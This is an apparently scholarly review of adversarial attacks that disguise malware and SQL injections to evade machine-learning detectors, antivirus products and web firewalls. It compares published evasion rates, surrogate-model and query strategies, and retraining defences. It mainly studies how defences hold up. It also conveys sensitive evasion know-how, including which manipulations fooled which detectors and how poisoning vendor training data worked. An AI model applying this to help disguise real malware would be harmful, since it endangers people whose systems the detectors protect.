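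Researchers dispute how much side effects matter in practice. Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to calculate side effects exactly in advance when files and features differ as much as they do for software. Scano and colleagues disagree, at least for Drebin, an Android detector whose features record whether an app contains particular items, such as permissions or web addresses. They report that simple text matching is enough to work out which Drebin features each change adds or hides. With that information, an attacker can avoid a change that looks best on its own but adds a feature that cancels the gain.

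In preliminary experiments for *PAD* (2023), side effects did not notably weaken attacks on a refined version of Drebin's features. Side effects therefore seem to be more of an inconvenience than a barrier to attacking this kind of detector. But Drebin's features are unusually easy to read, and the result may not hold for detectors that use statistics computed over a whole file.

### The attack as an optimisation

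RAMEN, the framework that Demetrio and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoids working backwards from numbers. The attacker first settles on a set of changes that leave the program working, and then searches only among the settings of those changes. The aim is to minimise:

F(t) = L(f(φ(h(z, t))), y)

The formula is easiest to read from the inside outwards:

- z is the original malicious program.
- t is the list of settings for the permitted changes, such as the values of added bytes.
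- h applies those changes to z and returns a working program.
- φ computes the features of that program.
- f turns the features into a score, which is higher the more malicious the program appears.
- y is the label the attacker wants, "harmless".
- L, the loss, measures how far the score is from one that fits that label.

F(t) is therefore a single number for each choice of settings t, and the attacker looks for the settings that make it smallest. The detector accepts the resulting file if its score is below the threshold. In the toy example, t is the number of added strings, n, and the loss can be the score itself, 2 − 0.25n.

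The minimisation does not keep a program working, because only h encodes how programs work. A tool with an h designed for pictures will therefore produce broken programs, even if its search method is excellent.

GAMMA is a specific attack of this type. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *Functionality-Preserving Black-Box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, designed it to add content from harmless programs while keeping the addition small. It minimises:

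F(s) = f(x ⊕ s) + λ · C(s), subject to q ≤ T

The symbols differ somewhat from RAMEN's. The program itself is now x, and s is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, each setting how much of one block of harmless content to add. The altered program is x ⊕ s, and f both computes the features and scores them. C(s) is the size of the added content, and λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets the penalty per unit of size. The number of queries used so far is q, and T is the most the attacker allows.

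Suppose one candidate adds 0.2 megabytes and scores 0.30, while another adds 2 megabytes and scores 0.10. With a penalty of 0.1 per megabyte, their totals are 0.32 and 0.30, so the larger file is chosen because its total is lower. If the penalty doubles, the totals become 0.34 and 0.50, and the smaller file is chosen. The penalty is a rough substitute for plausibility, since a file that has grown enormously may attract attention for its size alone.

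The best solution under the formula may still be detected as malware. If λ is very large, the best solution adds almost nothing and leaves the malware detectable. The attacker therefore has to choose λ carefully and check the detector's verdict at the end.

When a detector returns only a label, GAMMA sets f to 0 for an accepted file and to infinity for a blocked one. The search then amounts to trying random additions until one succeeds and making it smaller, because only size affects F among accepted files. This can work if enough harmless content eventually outweighs the malicious features, as in the toy example.

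### Searching with gradients or queries

A gradient shows which direction of change would lower the loss fastest. An attacker with full knowledge of a neural network can calculate the gradient for a file's features and then look for a real file that comes close to the result. The RAMEN paper gives an example with a network that represents each byte as a point, with byte 0 at (1, 2) and byte 1 at (1, 5). The gradient step moves byte 0 to (1, 4.5), where there is no byte, so the attack picks the nearest one, byte 1.

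This rounding can undo some of the gain. The attacker can repeat the process, computing a new gradient for the modified file. Rounding is quick when every byte has its own point, but features such as each byte value's share of the file have no such shortcut. Models made of decision trees also have no gradient to follow.

A query-based search skips the backward step. GAMMA uses a genetic algorithm that starts with a group of random settings. It builds a file from each setting and submits each file to the detector for a score. It then keeps the best settings, mixes them, makes a few random changes and scores the new group. Each score is for a complete file, so it reflects any side effects and the attacker does not have to predict them.

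Searching without gradients takes many queries. Twenty candidates in each of fifty rounds require 1,000 queries for one malicious program, whereas a gradient would directly give the direction of change. An attacker can avoid most of these queries by using gradients from a surrogate model, but the attack then works only if the resulting sample also evades the real detector.

Most query-based attacks also lack mathematical guarantees. *A New Formulation for Zeroth-Order Optimization of Adversarial EXEmples in Malware Detection* (2024) presents an attack whose search has them, and criticises earlier attacks for relying on largely random heuristics. These guarantees concern how well the search minimises the formula, so they can't help if the detector catches every working variant.

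Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, states formally that a malicious program isn't guaranteed to have a variant that still works and that the detector accepts. Rullo adds that even if such variants exist, no fixed number of attempts guarantees success for every program, detector and attack. This is a worst-case result that also covers badly designed attacks, so it doesn't show that a particular detector is hard to evade.

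Designers can shrink the set of accepted variants by using a monotonic classifier, in which an added feature can raise the malware score but never lower it. The toy detector would become monotonic if benign strings had no weight, and adding them would then no longer help the attacker. But the detector would also block a harmless program with one suspicious import and three benign strings, because its score would rise from −0.25 to 0.5. Pierazzi and colleagues report that monotonic classifiers for Windows malware had many false positives and an average fall of 13% in the detection rate.

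### A check that ignores strings

Suppose the product from the toy example also runs each program in an isolated machine, and a second model classifies the program's behaviour. The product blocks a file if either model flags it. Adding nine strings still lowers the first model's score to −0.25. But the second model doesn't count strings, so it flags the file however many are added, and the product still blocks it.

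Demetrio and colleagues acknowledge that GAMMA, too, does not work against systems whose features come from running the program, because it changes the file's structure but not its execution. This keeps the malware working, but it also leaves evidence for a behavioural detector.

An attacker could respond by changing how the program acts while keeping its purpose. Preserved semantics requires keeping only the actions the attacker cares about, and a thief may be able to copy a document in several ways. These changes are much more likely than added text to break the program, so they need a different manipulation function and a more demanding test. The same file would also have to get past both models.

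Fooling the static model may still gain the attacker some time if the behavioural check runs only after the program has started on the victim's computer.

### What a general-purpose module lacks

The formulas show which parts of an attack a framework can supply to all its users. The search method is general, because a genetic algorithm can adjust settings for pictures, spreadsheets or programs. Three other parts depend on the kind of object or on the particular defence.

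One requirement is the manipulation function, h, which must follow each format's own rules about what the attacker may change. A function that safely adds content to a Windows program is useless for a web request, which must still reach the flaw in the website, or for a phishing page, which must still persuade someone to type a password.

The module must also test whether its output still works, or it will count broken files as successes. This weakness also appears outside malware research. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), nobody had checked whether traffic altered by existing problem-space attacks on learned network detectors could still do harm.

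Finally, the search needs a way to submit many samples and learn the verdict on each. If a product alerts an analyst but not the user, the search receives no verdict. A delayed verdict can also mislead it. For example, a module that recorded only Defender's first response to the fake Flash update of 2017 would have reported a successful evasion. Repeated queries may also expose the attacker. Demetrio and colleagues suggest that defenders could look for series of related files from the same source.

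Supporters of these tools can reply that specialised libraries already fill the first gap for some formats, as secml-malware does for Windows programs. Its manipulations, which add content or change a file's structure, also reduce the second problem, because the attacker doesn't have to run every candidate during the search.

Altered samples still need a test, because a change that the file format allows can break a particular program, for example one that checks its own file for tampering. For RAMEN, Demetrio and colleagues used a Windows virtual machine to develop and debug the manipulations, but did not run all the altered samples in it. Scano and colleagues report that earlier Android attacks said to preserve function, including the one by Pierazzi's group, often produced apps that could not be rebuilt or no longer worked properly. Running the final sample once takes little work compared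 with testing thousands of candidates, so a module could reasonably include this step for the formats it supports.

The query channel is harder to package, because the vendor decides who can query a detector and how much it reveals.

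## Laboratory experiments on research detectors

Many laboratory attacks on Windows malware detectors use one of two freely available models. MalConv, which Raff and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a neural network that reads up to two megabytes of a file's raw bytes and returns a probability that the file is malware. It learns useful byte patterns from labelled examples, without built-in definitions of file headers or imported functions.

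The other model is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees trained on EMBER, a dataset of Windows programs from the security company Endgame. Each tree sorts files by a series of simple tests, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The trees' input is 2,381 numbers computed from the file, rather than the file itself. Engineers chose what these numbers represent, such as how often each byte value occurs and which functions the program imports.

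Researchers can run both models on their own computers, read the exact score and send as many queries as they like. Neither model has signatures, reputation checks or behavioural monitoring behind it. The thresholds are also unrealistically low. Before attacking the models, Demetrio and colleagues tested them on 15,000 malicious and 15,000 harmless files. The trees caught 95% of the malware and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the harmless files, while MalConv caught 69% and wrongly flagged 3.5%. In a company whose staff open a million harmless files a month, either model would raise at least 35,000 false alarms. A vendor would have to raise the threshold, which would make evasion easier.

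### A game against the detector

*Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2017), presented at the Black Hat security conference, treats evasion as a game for reinforcement learning, which trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding actions that lead to a good outcome. Each game starts with one malicious Windows file. On every turn, the agent receives a numerical summary of the file and picks a type of change, such as renaming a section or adding bytes at the end, and the detector classifies the result. The agent earns a reward if the detector classifies the file as benign, and loses if it has not succeeded after twenty changes.

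The target was an early version of the gradient-boosted trees. The researchers trained one agent that saw only the detector's verdict and another that also earned a small reward whenever the score fell, each on up to 100,000 games. They then tried both on 200 files kept back from training, and compared them with changes picked at random:

| Method | Evasion rate | Files out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
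| Random changes (average of ten runs) | 13% | 26 |
| Agent that saw the score | 14% | 28 |
| Agent that saw only the verdict | 16% | 32 |

With 200 files, a rate near 15% can easily vary by two or three percentage points by chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the training helped. The agent with more information did slightly worse, and Anderson and colleagues suspected that the small immediate rewards had made it short-sighted.

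They called their target a "toy model" and expected their results to be better than an attacker would get in practice, because the agent's summary of the file used the same features as the detector. They chose changes that should leave a program working but did not report running the altered files. They also gave no detection rate for the 200 files before alteration.

The researchers also uploaded twenty altered files to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus engines. The median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 31 to 18 out of 63. This drop is larger than the evasion rates would suggest, but the sample is tiny and the researchers report no figure for randomly altered files.

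Later attacks on the same kinds of model did much better. Hrdonka and Jureček (2026), in *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, collected these evasion rates from earlier work:

| Attack | MalConv | Gradient-boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| The 2017 agent's software, as a later group measured it | 32.5% | 15% |
| MAB-Malware (2022) | 97.7% | 74.7% |
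| MERLIN (2022) | Almost 100% | 80% |
| *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* | 11.4% | 53.8% |

MalConv appears almost defenceless in two rows of the table but fairly robust in the last, where the trees were easier to evade. The groups used different samples, allowed different changes to them, and may have trained their copies of the models differently. Each evasion rate therefore applies only to one attack on one copy of a detector, so readers can't use the rates to rank the two designs.

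### GAMMA and the value of harmless content

GAMMA, the attack whose formula balances the detector's score against the size of the added material, needs no training phase. It borrows content from harmless programs, whereas the 2017 agent mostly added random bytes. Demetrio and colleagues drew 500 malicious files at random from their collection and allowed up to 510 queries for each. The table gives the share of files that each model still detected after about 500 queries, with the score visible to the attacker:

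| Place of the added content | Penalty on size | Trees still detect | Average addition | MalConv still detects | Average addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the file | Light | 28% | 941 KB | 6% | 927 KB |
| End of the file | Heavy | 52% | 302 KB | 63% | 298 KB |
| New sections | Light | 14% | 1,227 KB | 4% | 935 KB |
| New sections | Heavy | 57% | 356 KB | 39% | 359 KB |

These percentages are shares of all 500 files, including any that a model missed from the start. If the 500 resembled the full collection, MalConv caught about 345 before alteration and 20 after the most successful attack, an evasion rate of about 94% among the files it originally caught. The same calculation gives about 85% for the trees. The correction is small because the attack was so effective.

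The most successful additions were roughly three times as large as the original malware, which averaged 343 KB. Under a heavy penalty, the files only about doubled in size, but the detectors caught far more of them.

Hiding the score did little to protect either model. When GAMMA received only the verdict and made 30 queries per file, MalConv detected 4% to 6% of the files and the trees detected 31% to 35%. More queries mainly reduced the amount of content added. For attacks that can keep adding harmless content, the number of queries needed therefore seems a less serious obstacle than HopSkipJump's limit of 50,000 suggested. At ten seconds per check, 30 queries take five minutes.

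Adding random bytes instead of harmless content barely lowered the detection rate, so size alone did not fool the models. The researchers also packed 1,000 malicious and 1,000 harmless programs with UPX, a common packing tool. Both models then rated the harmless programs as more likely to be malicious, and the malicious ones about the same as before. Packed programs are common in malware collections and rare among the harmless examples, so the models had probably learned to treat packing as a sign of malware. Packing, a classical evasion technique, failed where an adversarial attack succeeded, although the researchers thought that a packer the models had never seen would do better.

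Demetrio and colleagues did not run the altered files, relying instead on the fact that Windows never executes the added content.

To test transfer, they altered 200 files to evade the trees and submitted them to VirusTotal. On average, 46.6 of its 70 engines had detected the originals, and 34.5 detected the altered versions. Adding 50 KB of random bytes to the originals instead lowered the average to 40.8, so nearly half of the drop might have come from changing the files at all. However, the random additions were probably much smaller than GAMMA's, so the comparison favours the attack.

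The average also combines very different results for individual engines. Among nine well-known products, which the researchers did not name, one engine's detection rate fell from 93.5% to 30.5%, while another's fell only from 83.5% to 73%. A third fell from 85% to 43.5%, but random bytes alone had brought it down to 46%. That engine may have relied on something as simple as a signature that any change to the file would disturb.

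### MalConv on Linux

Researchers have studied attacks on Windows programs far more than attacks on Linux programs, although Linux is common on cloud servers and small connected devices. Hrdonka and Jureček built a generator for ELF, the standard format for Linux programs. It makes many altered copies of a file, keeps the few that the detector scores lowest and alters those again. The attacker needs the detector's score but doesn't need to know how the detector works internally. They left out the genetic algorithm's step of mixing two candidates because mixed programs break easily.

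The researchers attacked a copy of MalConv that they had trained themselves. It detected 155 of 160 malicious test files, and the generator got 105 of those 155 past it, an evasion rate of 67.74% that press accounts repeated. The average malware probability MalConv assigned fell by 0.50. The paper doesn't report how many queries the attack needed, but the search scores so many combinations of changes that each file probably took hundreds.

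Hrdonka and Jureček then repeated the attack with some of its tools removed. Nearly all of its success came from adding text typical of harmless programs. The success rate fell to 3.9% when the generator had to rely mainly on random data, and none of the 155 files evaded detection when the generator could only rewrite the program's instructions. The position of the added text in the file made little difference. This copy of MalConv therefore behaved rather like the invented detector that subtracted points for benign strings.

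The attacker did not need the training data either. Text from harmless files outside the training set worked almost as well as text from the training set, with rates of 67.1% and 67.7% respectively.

The main reason for caution is that Hrdonka and Jureček trained the model on only 882 files, half of them malicious, and they acknowledge that this dataset is small. A network may rely on text when it has too few examples to learn anything better. In 2023, Kosikowski and colleagues reported an evasion rate of only 8.4% for their own Linux tool against MalConv.

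The paper leaves fuller execution testing to future work, so it is unclear how many of the 105 files still ran. Breakage probably doesn't explain the whole result, since the changes the paper describes as safest, which don't alter the program's structure, still reached 49.7%.

### Eleven techniques on the same files

Most papers report how often one attack succeeds, but Rullo compared eleven attacks from the secml-malware library on the same 285 Windows files. The files included five from each of 57 malware families (groups of related programs). The target was again MalConv, this time trained on about 44,500 malicious files and a similar number of harmless ones. Six attacks used full knowledge of the model and ran for up to 15 rounds per file. The other five were versions of GAMMA and ran for up to 80 rounds.

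The attacks did not stop at their first success, so one file could yield several evading samples. The results for five of the techniques, and for all eleven together, show how uneven they were:

| Technique | Evading samples | Files that yielded none | Families that yielded none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA, content between sections | 2,443 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| GAMMA, content at the end | 677 | 55% | 33% |
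| GAMMA, extra imported functions | 288 | 79% | 54% |
| White-box, longer header | 272 | 44% | 12% |
| White-box, altered header fields | 9 | 98% | 91% |
| All eleven | 4,336 | 1.7% | 0% |

One technique produced more than half of all the samples. Adding imported functions yielded 288 samples from 285 files, an average of about one each, but almost four in five files yielded none. The number of samples per family also varied, from 2 to 155. A tester who tried one technique from a framework's menu on one file could easily conclude that the detector was robust, or that it was hopeless, depending on the choice.

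Rullo presents these results as a weakness of adversarial generation, because he wants a dependable supply of varied samples for training detectors. An attacker needs only one sample that works, so the last row matters most to an attacker. At least one of the eleven techniques succeeded on 98.3% of the files, all but about five. Rullo doesn't state how many of the 285 files MalConv detected before alteration, but they were in its training data, so it probably detected nearly all of them.

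Full knowledge of the model gave no clear advantage, since the most productive technique used only the detector's output. But the white-box techniques had fewer rounds, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of access is more useful.

Rullo did not run the altered files. This hardly matters for training a detector, but it makes 98.3% an upper limit on what an attacker could use. Running all eleven techniques on the five files of one family took about eleven hours, and checking each result in an isolated machine would have taken longer.

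### Web firewalls, where checking is easy

In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a web form, and a carelessly written website passes it to its database as part of a command. One job of a web application firewall is to block such requests. Researchers find these attacks much easier to study than malware. Queries are short, so the firewall can score them quickly, and SQL has clear rules about which rewrites preserve a query's meaning. Testers can check a doubtful rewrite by running it on a practice database.

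In *WAF-A-MoLE*, Demetrio, Valenza and colleagues (2020) built a tool that uses these rules to rewrite a malicious query in several ways. It keeps the versions that lower the firewall's score and rewrites those again. They tested it on nine models trained on software-generated data, because they could find no public collection of harmless queries. The attacker could see the models' scores but not their internal workings.

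The experiment compared one run of the tool's guided search with the best result from 100 runs of random rewriting. Random rewriting did well against several models but failed against the four that represented a query as a graph of its parts. The guided search got past those four as well, with more effort. Feedback from the detector made an obvious difference in this experiment, unlike in the one with the 2017 agent.

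All the runs started from a single malicious query, so the experiment does not give an evasion rate. The researchers relied on the language's rules to keep the meaning of the rewritten queries unchanged, and did not report running them. In a separate test, one of the nine models flagged nearly every harmless query, so no website could have used it. The researchers did not test firewalls that combine a model with hand-written rules, which they noted were becoming common.

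In a much larger experiment, Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026), in *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, had language models write 240,000 malicious queries and tested about 200,000 of them against ten firewalls, without access to the firewalls' internals. Versions of their best system got up to 92.5% of queries past one learned research firewall and 80.5% past another. The same system got between 0% and 5.7% past ModSecurity and Coraza, two open-source firewalls with hand-written rules. Another generator got 16.3% past one ModSecurity configuration.

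The language models wrote new queries instead of altering ones that the firewall had already caught, so these rates include attacks that it would have missed anyway and are not evasion rates in the strict sense. Stock queries modelled on those of an older testing tool got through 15% of the time on average across the ten firewalls, compared with 22.7% for the best new system.

Karakoc and Yilmaz also ran the queries against a deliberately vulnerable website with a real database. Between 60% and 64% of their best system's queries worked, compared with 21% to 37% for the older generators. If working and getting past the firewall were independent, a bypass rate of 92.5% would mean that between 55% and 59% of the queries did both, which is more than a third lower than the bypass rate alone. This is the only one of these experiments that ran its attacks and reported how many worked.

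Hand-written rules did worse against a search that had access to their scores. *ModSec-AdvLearn* (2023) used WAF-A-MoLE to attack ModSecurity, with up to 2,000 queries per attack, and found ModSecurity's standard configuration significantly vulnerable. ModSecurity adds up points for the rules a request triggers, and the tool could track this total as it fell. Outside attackers usually can't see the total, so their task is considerably harder.

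### Retraining the detector

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the defender adds correctly labelled adversarial samples to the training data and retrains the model. Anderson and colleagues recommended it in 2017 as a way to patch a model's blind spots. However, a model that learns to treat disguised malware as malicious may also flag harmless programs that resemble the disguise.

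Rullo measured how retraining affected MalConv's false-positive rate. The original model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless files. He retrained it with samples from the eleven techniques, and separately with his own method, Phantomware, which creates artificial points in the model's internal representation without building a file. Phantomware raised the false-positive rate to between 1% and 8%, depending on the malware family used. The adversarial samples had a similar effect, but for three families they pushed the rate above 10%. At 8%, the company with a million harmless files a month would get 80,000 false alarms.

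Both methods improved the detection of new malware. Phantomware raised the share of newly appeared variants that the model caught from 89% to 98%. The retrained model also caught 1,886 of 1,961 adversarial samples, or 96%. But those samples targeted the original MalConv, and Rullo did not search for new ones against the retrained version. An attacker who could query the updated detector would search again, so this result gives little indication of how long the protection would last.

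Retraining on more adversarial samples did not reliably improve detection. The original model caught one of ten new variants of the Vflooder family. Retraining it on five samples from one technique raised this to ten, while retraining on 49 samples from another raised it only to four, because the 49 were too similar to each other to help much.

Kozák and colleagues avoided retraining the main model by putting a second detector, EXE-scanner, behind it and training that detector only on adversarial samples. Rullo reports that EXE-scanner raised the detection rate from 91% to over 97%, but notes that its makers tested it with the same attacks they had used to train it.

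*ModSec-AdvLearn* trains a model to learn how much weight to give each of ModSecurity's rules. Its test is harder because WAF-A-MoLE searches for new attacks against each retrained model. The researchers used 2,000 such attacks from each of two datasets and describe their defence as 85% more robust than ordinary ModSecurity. Part of that gain comes from learning better weights, which improved detection even without adversarial training. WAF-A-MoLE also produced the training attacks, so the figure may not hold for other ways of rewriting a query.

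They trained on rewritten queries, rather than only on altered numbers, because a simulation that lets the attacker switch each rule on or off separately is too pessimistic. A real rewrite that avoids one rule may trigger another, similar to the side effects in malware.

Attacking only a detector's numerical input can also make it look stronger than it is. In *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (2026), such an attack lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.81% to 99.77%. When the researchers rewrote actual queries, the model resisted most of the changes, but an attacker could still get past it by placing comments inside the query.

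### From the model to the product

These experiments make it hard to justify relying on a static model alone. Independent groups got large shares of their samples past MalConv, the EMBER trees and several learned firewalls, often without knowing the model's internals. The low evasion rates in some papers are weak evidence that a detector is robust, because Rullo's comparison suggests that an attacker who fails with one technique can often succeed with another.

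The evidence that these attacks would work against deployed antivirus products is much weaker. None of the malware papers described here reported running the altered files to see whether they still did harm. The detectors also did not change during the attack, whereas a vendor that received 500 related files from one computer could block the sender or add a signature for what the files had in common. Nor was there a behavioural detector to catch what the laboratory models missed, and GAMMA's changes would not have fooled one.

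The firewall results may carry over more directly. A request that passes the firewall goes straight to the website, and usually no product runs it in isolation first. The attack still fails if the website handles its database commands properly, even when the query gets past the model.

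## Tests against commercial security products

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) built two large collections of altered Windows malware for other researchers to use. They found that the same altered files can defeat a research model almost every time and still fail against most leading antivirus products.

The researchers ran five attack programs, known as generators. GAMMA and MAB-Malware had already done well against research models. AMG comes from *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, and here it made changes at random. Pesidious uses a neural network to generate harmless-looking parts for a program, and MalwareTotal learns which sequences of changes work. MalwareTotal ran twice, with a different target model each time, so each original file could have up to six altered versions. The researchers kept one version of each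 file, usually the one with the lowest score from the 2018 EMBER trees, with a preference for files that had not grown much.

| Collection | Original files | EMBER caught before alteration | Of these, EMBER accepted afterwards | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by malware family | 44,607 | 18,750 | 18,441 | 98.4% |
| Sorted by malware type | 34,327 | 25,204 | 23,239 | 92.2% |

The final collections contain 44,347 and 33,596 altered files, but the evasion rates apply only to the originals that EMBER had detected. The rates are also based on the best of several attempts on each file, which the researchers chose using the same model they were trying to evade.

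EMBER was also a weak target: it missed 58% of the family-sorted malware before anyone altered it, so an attacker would not have needed an adversarial tool for those files. A newer classifier from *EMBER2024* (2025), the successor to the EMBER dataset, caught 97.6% of the same unaltered malware. The generators had much less success against it, and Košťál and Jureček concluded that none of them seemed able to evade advanced classifiers within reasonable limits.

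The researchers tested commercial products through VirusTotal, which at the time collected verdicts from 70 engines. They looked separately at ten products top-rated by AV-TEST, a testing laboratory. Most of the ten resisted the altered files well, and the generators could not consistently evade them, but a few products did worse. Some of the other engines missed many altered files from most of the generators. The researchers removed the vendors' names and charted each product's results, so there is no single commercial figure to compare with 98.4%.

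The generators tuned against EMBER did particularly badly against the leading products. Pesidious and GAMMA, which were tuned against other models, generally did better. The test may also have overstated the products' detection rates, because the researchers kept the versions of their files that did best against EMBER. Some of the versions they discarded would have lowered the products' detection rates more. An attacker would instead choose files by their results against the product.

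The researchers did not test whether the altered files still worked, and they acknowledge that some may be faulty. When they checked the collections, they found that Pesidious had sometimes returned the same file for several different originals (332 cases in one collection and 2,143 in the other). In about 500 more cases, it had returned the original unchanged. They replaced all these files. A generator that kept producing the same harmless file would appear to succeed every time if it were judged only by the detector's verdicts.

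### Why published rates differ so much

Earlier tests on commercial products produced rates from about 2% to almost 99%. Košťál and Jureček collected these figures from the generators' makers:

| Attack | Against research models | Against commercial products |
|---|---|---|
| AMG, trained agent | 53.8% | 2.3% on average |
| MAB-Malware | 74% to 97% | 32% to 48% |
| GAMMA, as MalwareTotal's makers measured it | 74.3% | 17.3% and 14.9% |
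| MalwareTotal | 98.7% | 92.6% and 98.5% |

The MalwareTotal paper reports tests on two unnamed products, so its high evasion rates may not apply to others. Košťál and Jureček did not repeat that test exactly, because they had to replace MalwareTotal's packing program and retrain its agent.

In AMG's tests, random changes evaded 11.7% of the commercial engines' detections on average, about five times the trained agent's rate. The agent had apparently learned to exploit EMBER's weaknesses, which helped little against other detectors. The 2017 reinforcement-learning agent had a similar result in one test. It lowered the median number of VirusTotal engines that flagged a file from 54 to 26 out of 65, but random changes lowered it to 16.

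These comparisons are a good reason to distrust any product test that doesn't include random changes. If random changes work as well as an attack designed by studying a model, the attack's success is very little evidence that studying the model helped.

### What a VirusTotal scan measures

VirusTotal lets a researcher get verdicts from dozens of products without buying and installing them. According to *EMBER2024*, its engines use a mixture of signatures, heuristics and machine learning. The researcher can see that an engine no longer flags a modified file, but not which of these methods caught the original.

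The engine may also behave differently from the product a customer installs. Košťál and Jureček warn that vendors may use other settings on VirusTotal, for example by leaving out the cloud service's analysis of running programs. The verdicts also come from scanning the file, so they don't reflect a product's behavioural monitoring. A customer's computer might therefore block a file that the same vendor's engine accepts on VirusTotal. The engine could also flag a file that the installed product accepts, because a vendor can use stricter settings on VirusTotal, where a false alarm interrupts nobody's work.

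The date of the scan also affects the results. New malware often goes undetected for a while. *EMBER2024* includes 6,315 malicious files that every engine missed at first, but that enough engines flagged at least 30 days later to be labelled malicious. In most experiments, the original files come from public collections, so vendors have had time to write signatures for them, whereas each altered file is new. Some of the fall in detections may therefore occur because the altered files are new. A fairer test would also include new malware that nobody had altered to fool a model.

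Different antivirus engines' verdicts are not independent of each other. *MAB-Malware* (first version 2020, conference paper 2022) found that some attacks transferred between similar antivirus systems. If several engines share a component, one change can remove several detections at once.

VirusTotal shares submitted files with antivirus companies. This makes it a poor place for attackers to test malware, because vendors receive copies before the attack. It also complicates research, since a vendor may later detect a sample only because a researcher submitted it.

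Altered files that reach vendors could also poison their models if the vendors train on them with the wrong labels. Košťál and Jureček simulated this. Before poisoning, 26.1% of the altered files in the family-sorted collection evaded a newly trained classifier. When altered malware mislabelled as harmless made up 0.5% of the training data, the rate rose to 92.8%. The classifier's performance on ordinary test files hardly changed, so a vendor that checked only those files would probably have missed the damage.

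The family-sorted files were very similar, and a classifier trained on them did badly on the other collection, so the 92.8% figure is a poor guide to what would happen with a vendor's much larger training set. When the researchers labelled all the altered files correctly, training on them generally lowered the evasion rate.

### Imitating a product with a limited number of queries

Installing a product gives a researcher more control over the test, but the product normally returns only a label. In *Offensive Applications of Machine Learning in Cybersecurity*, Rigaki (2025) classifies eight of eleven earlier black-box attacks on Windows detectors as needing a score, and she considers it unrealistic to expect one from antivirus products. She also doubts that attackers can send unlimited queries, because querying takes time and risks exposure.

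One response is to practise on a surrogate model. In *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, Rigaki and Garcia (2022) did this with four of the ten leading home antivirus products. With at most 4,000 queries per product, their best surrogates matched the product's verdict on at least 97% of files.

They then used GAMMA to make samples that fooled the surrogates, and tried these on the real products. Most surrogates led to evasion rates above 40% on two of the products, but none did very well against the other two. High agreement on ordinary files did not guarantee that adversarial samples would transfer. Attacking the products directly worked better but took much longer, and the researchers warn that a product connected to the internet can easily detect such attacks.

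A year later, the same researchers combined imitation and evasion in one method in *The Power of MEME* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2023). They first let a reinforcement-learning agent try changes on the real detector and record the verdicts, then trained a surrogate on these verdicts and a large public set of labelled examples. The agent practised on the surrogate and returned to the real detector for more verdicts, which the researchers used to improve the surrogate. Most of the agent's practice therefore required no queries to the real detector. Training used 2,048 queries in total, and the final test needed some more.

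The targets were three research models and one widely used antivirus product. The research models had stricter thresholds than those in the GAMMA experiments and wrongly flagged between 0.2% and 1% of harmless files. For each target, the researchers set aside 300 malicious files for the final test and repeated the experiment with five different selections. They counted only files that the target had detected before alteration, and allowed a total of four hours for training and testing.

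MEME's average evasion rates ranged from 32% to 73%, depending on the target. Against the antivirus product it averaged 59%. An agent that trained only on the real product, without the surrogate, also exceeded 50%, while random changes reached 40%. An attacker who learned nothing about the product could therefore have achieved about two-thirds of MEME's success rate. MEME's advantage over random changes was 19 percentage points, so the 59% figure alone would greatly overstate how much the learning contributed.

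The product ran offline, without the vendor's cloud service. It only scanned the files, so the test did not cover its behavioural monitoring. The researchers removed one type of change from the tool because it produced invalid programs, but they do not report running the final samples.

A query limit protects a product less than it might seem to, because an agent can reuse what it has learned. After the agent is trained, the attacker can have it alter a new file using only the surrogate, then submit the result to the product once. GAMMA has to search again for every file, and in most of these experiments it processed fewer than 100 files in the four hours. MEME's training queries are easier to justify for someone with many files to disguise than for an intruder who needs only one.

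The surrogates of the three research models agreed with their targets on 97% to 99% of files. Rigaki and Garcia give no such figure for the antivirus product. They also compared the ten most important features for each research model with the ten most important for its surrogate. The two lists shared nine features on average for one model but only four for the neural network, even though the neural network and its surrogate gave the same verdict 98.4% of the time. A surrogate can therefore reach the same verdict as its target for different reasons, which matters when an attacker uses the surrogate to decide what to change.

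### The bytes that decide a verdict

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, tried to find those reasons directly. They ran eleven antivirus products, ten commercial and one open-source, on their own computers. For each of about 120,000 malicious files, they changed parts of it and scanned it again until they found individual bytes whose alteration removed the detection. This took 67 queries per file on average.

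The files could be as large as a megabyte, but in 93% of cases, averaged over the products, fewer than twenty bytes were decisive. The researchers checked their method against the signatures that the open-source product publishes. They located the matching signature in almost 97% of the files they examined, and in 97% of those it overlapped with the decisive bytes they had found.

They then trained a surrogate for each product that predicts the decisive regions of a file as well as the verdict. It found 85% of the decisive bytes on average. Disguising only the predicted regions produced these results across the eleven products:

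| Attack | Average evasion rate | Added or changed content, relative to file size | Files that still worked, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMMA | 9.4% | 345% | 44 |
| MalGuise, another attack on Windows detectors | 20.9% | 11% | 39 |
| Disguising the predicted regions | 83.8% | 3% | 44 |

This comparison probably understates what GAMMA and MalGuise could do. Both searched against the new surrogates rather than the products themselves, so the low rates measure how well their samples transferred to the products. Yang and colleagues had also trained those surrogates to recognise malware despite added harmless content. In earlier experiments with other surrogates, GAMMA did much better against some products.

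The last column is unusual in this field because the researchers ran altered files to see whether they still worked. Four of the 48 files failed after GAMMA's changes, even though GAMMA is designed not to affect how a program runs. If the same proportion applied to the whole experiment, disguising the predicted regions would give a working, undetected file in about 77% of cases. But 48 files are a small sample, and the researchers selected them separately from the files used to measure the evasion rates.

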